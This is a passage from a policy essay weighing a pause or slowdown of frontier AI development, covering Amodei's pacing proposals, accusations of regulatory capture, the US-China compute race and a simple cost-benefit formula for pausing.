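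Amodei rejects a pause as "infeasible and undesirable", but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. In September he argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, because today's models are capable enough for researchers to learn from, whereas in 2023 researchers would have had little use for the time. Gould and Bostock reply that his current proposals would not provide even one extra year. Their objection is strong because they accept his view of how much time researchers need.

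The case for a longer stop depends on whether alignment needs more time than pacing could provide. An international agreement would also need China's consent and a reliable way to detect cheating. A company could stop alone without either, but unless its example changed what others did, it would mainly give up its influence over them.

### Regulatory capture and the race with China

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term describes rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Anthropic can afford auditors, evaluators and repeated risk assessments. A smaller company would have to start paying for all of these at once, just as it approached the frontier and became a serious competitor.

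The accusation is more persuasive for licensed testing than for the waiting period, which restricts whoever has the best new model. Anthropic is often that company, and it has already accepted a short version of the rule. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, so investors apparently did not expect the plan to cost it much. To justify rejecting the plan, critics would have to show that it would exclude competitors without making AI much safer.

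Westover fears almost the opposite kind of capture, in which auditors approve the leading companies' dangerous work. Stricter rules and independent auditors would reduce that danger but could raise costs for new companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that states should be free to pass stronger laws and that following the federal law should not shield a company from lawsuits. Both policies would limit the damage if a federal regulator became too friendly with the industry.

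Opponents also fear that a slowdown would let China take the lead. Parekh reports Amodei's own estimate that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. If the first country to build very powerful AI gained a lasting military advantage, losing even a few months could have serious consequences.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the main US advantage is having about nine times as much computing power as China. As AI takes over more research, that computing power allows for more automated researchers and more experiments. Suppose China has 1 unit of computing power and uses 64% of it, or 0.64 units, for capability research. If American companies had 9 units and could use at most 15% for capability research, they could still use 1.35 units, more than twice as much as China.

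Parrack considers the objection that China might combine its computing power while American companies do not, which would change the comparison. Three equal American companies would each have only 0.45 units for capability research. Parrack also discusses what would happen if export controls failed or the United States lost its lead by accident.

Slowing frontier AI development in the United States would probably slow China too. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues note that Chinese companies train on the output of American models and could steal American methods. Opponents of a slowdown therefore have to show that China would keep advancing at nearly its present speed without new American work to copy. They also have to assume that a faster American company could control what it built, since winning the race would otherwise do little good.

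### What delay would cost

Delay harms people even if nobody else takes the lead. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A one-year delay could mean many people die before a treatment exists.

In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the pseudonymous author wolajacy (2026) worries that a pause might never end, because AI progress depends on enormous investment that could disappear if investors lost confidence and might be hard to restore. wolajacy considers never building superintelligence worse than accepting a moderate risk of extinction. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) argues that a permanent stop is very unlikely, because people would not forget about a technology with such large benefits. She considers the harm from regulating too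 much tiny compared with the harm from regulating too little.

A pause is worthwhile if

reduction in risk × loss from catastrophe > benefits lost during the pause + chance it never ends × loss if it never ends

Suppose a catastrophe is a loss of 100, a year without the technology's benefits a loss of 1, and never developing it a loss of 80. A one-year pause that is certain to end has to reduce the risk of catastrophe by more than one percentage point to be worthwhile. If the pause has a 5% chance of becoming permanent, the expected loss from pausing rises to 1 + 0.05 × 80 = 5, so the risk has to fall by more than five points. Wolajacy would put the chance of a permanent stop much higher than Grace would, and neither has a close precedent to estimate it from. A fixed end date would reassure investors, but people who think alignment needs many years would have little reason to accept an early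 one.
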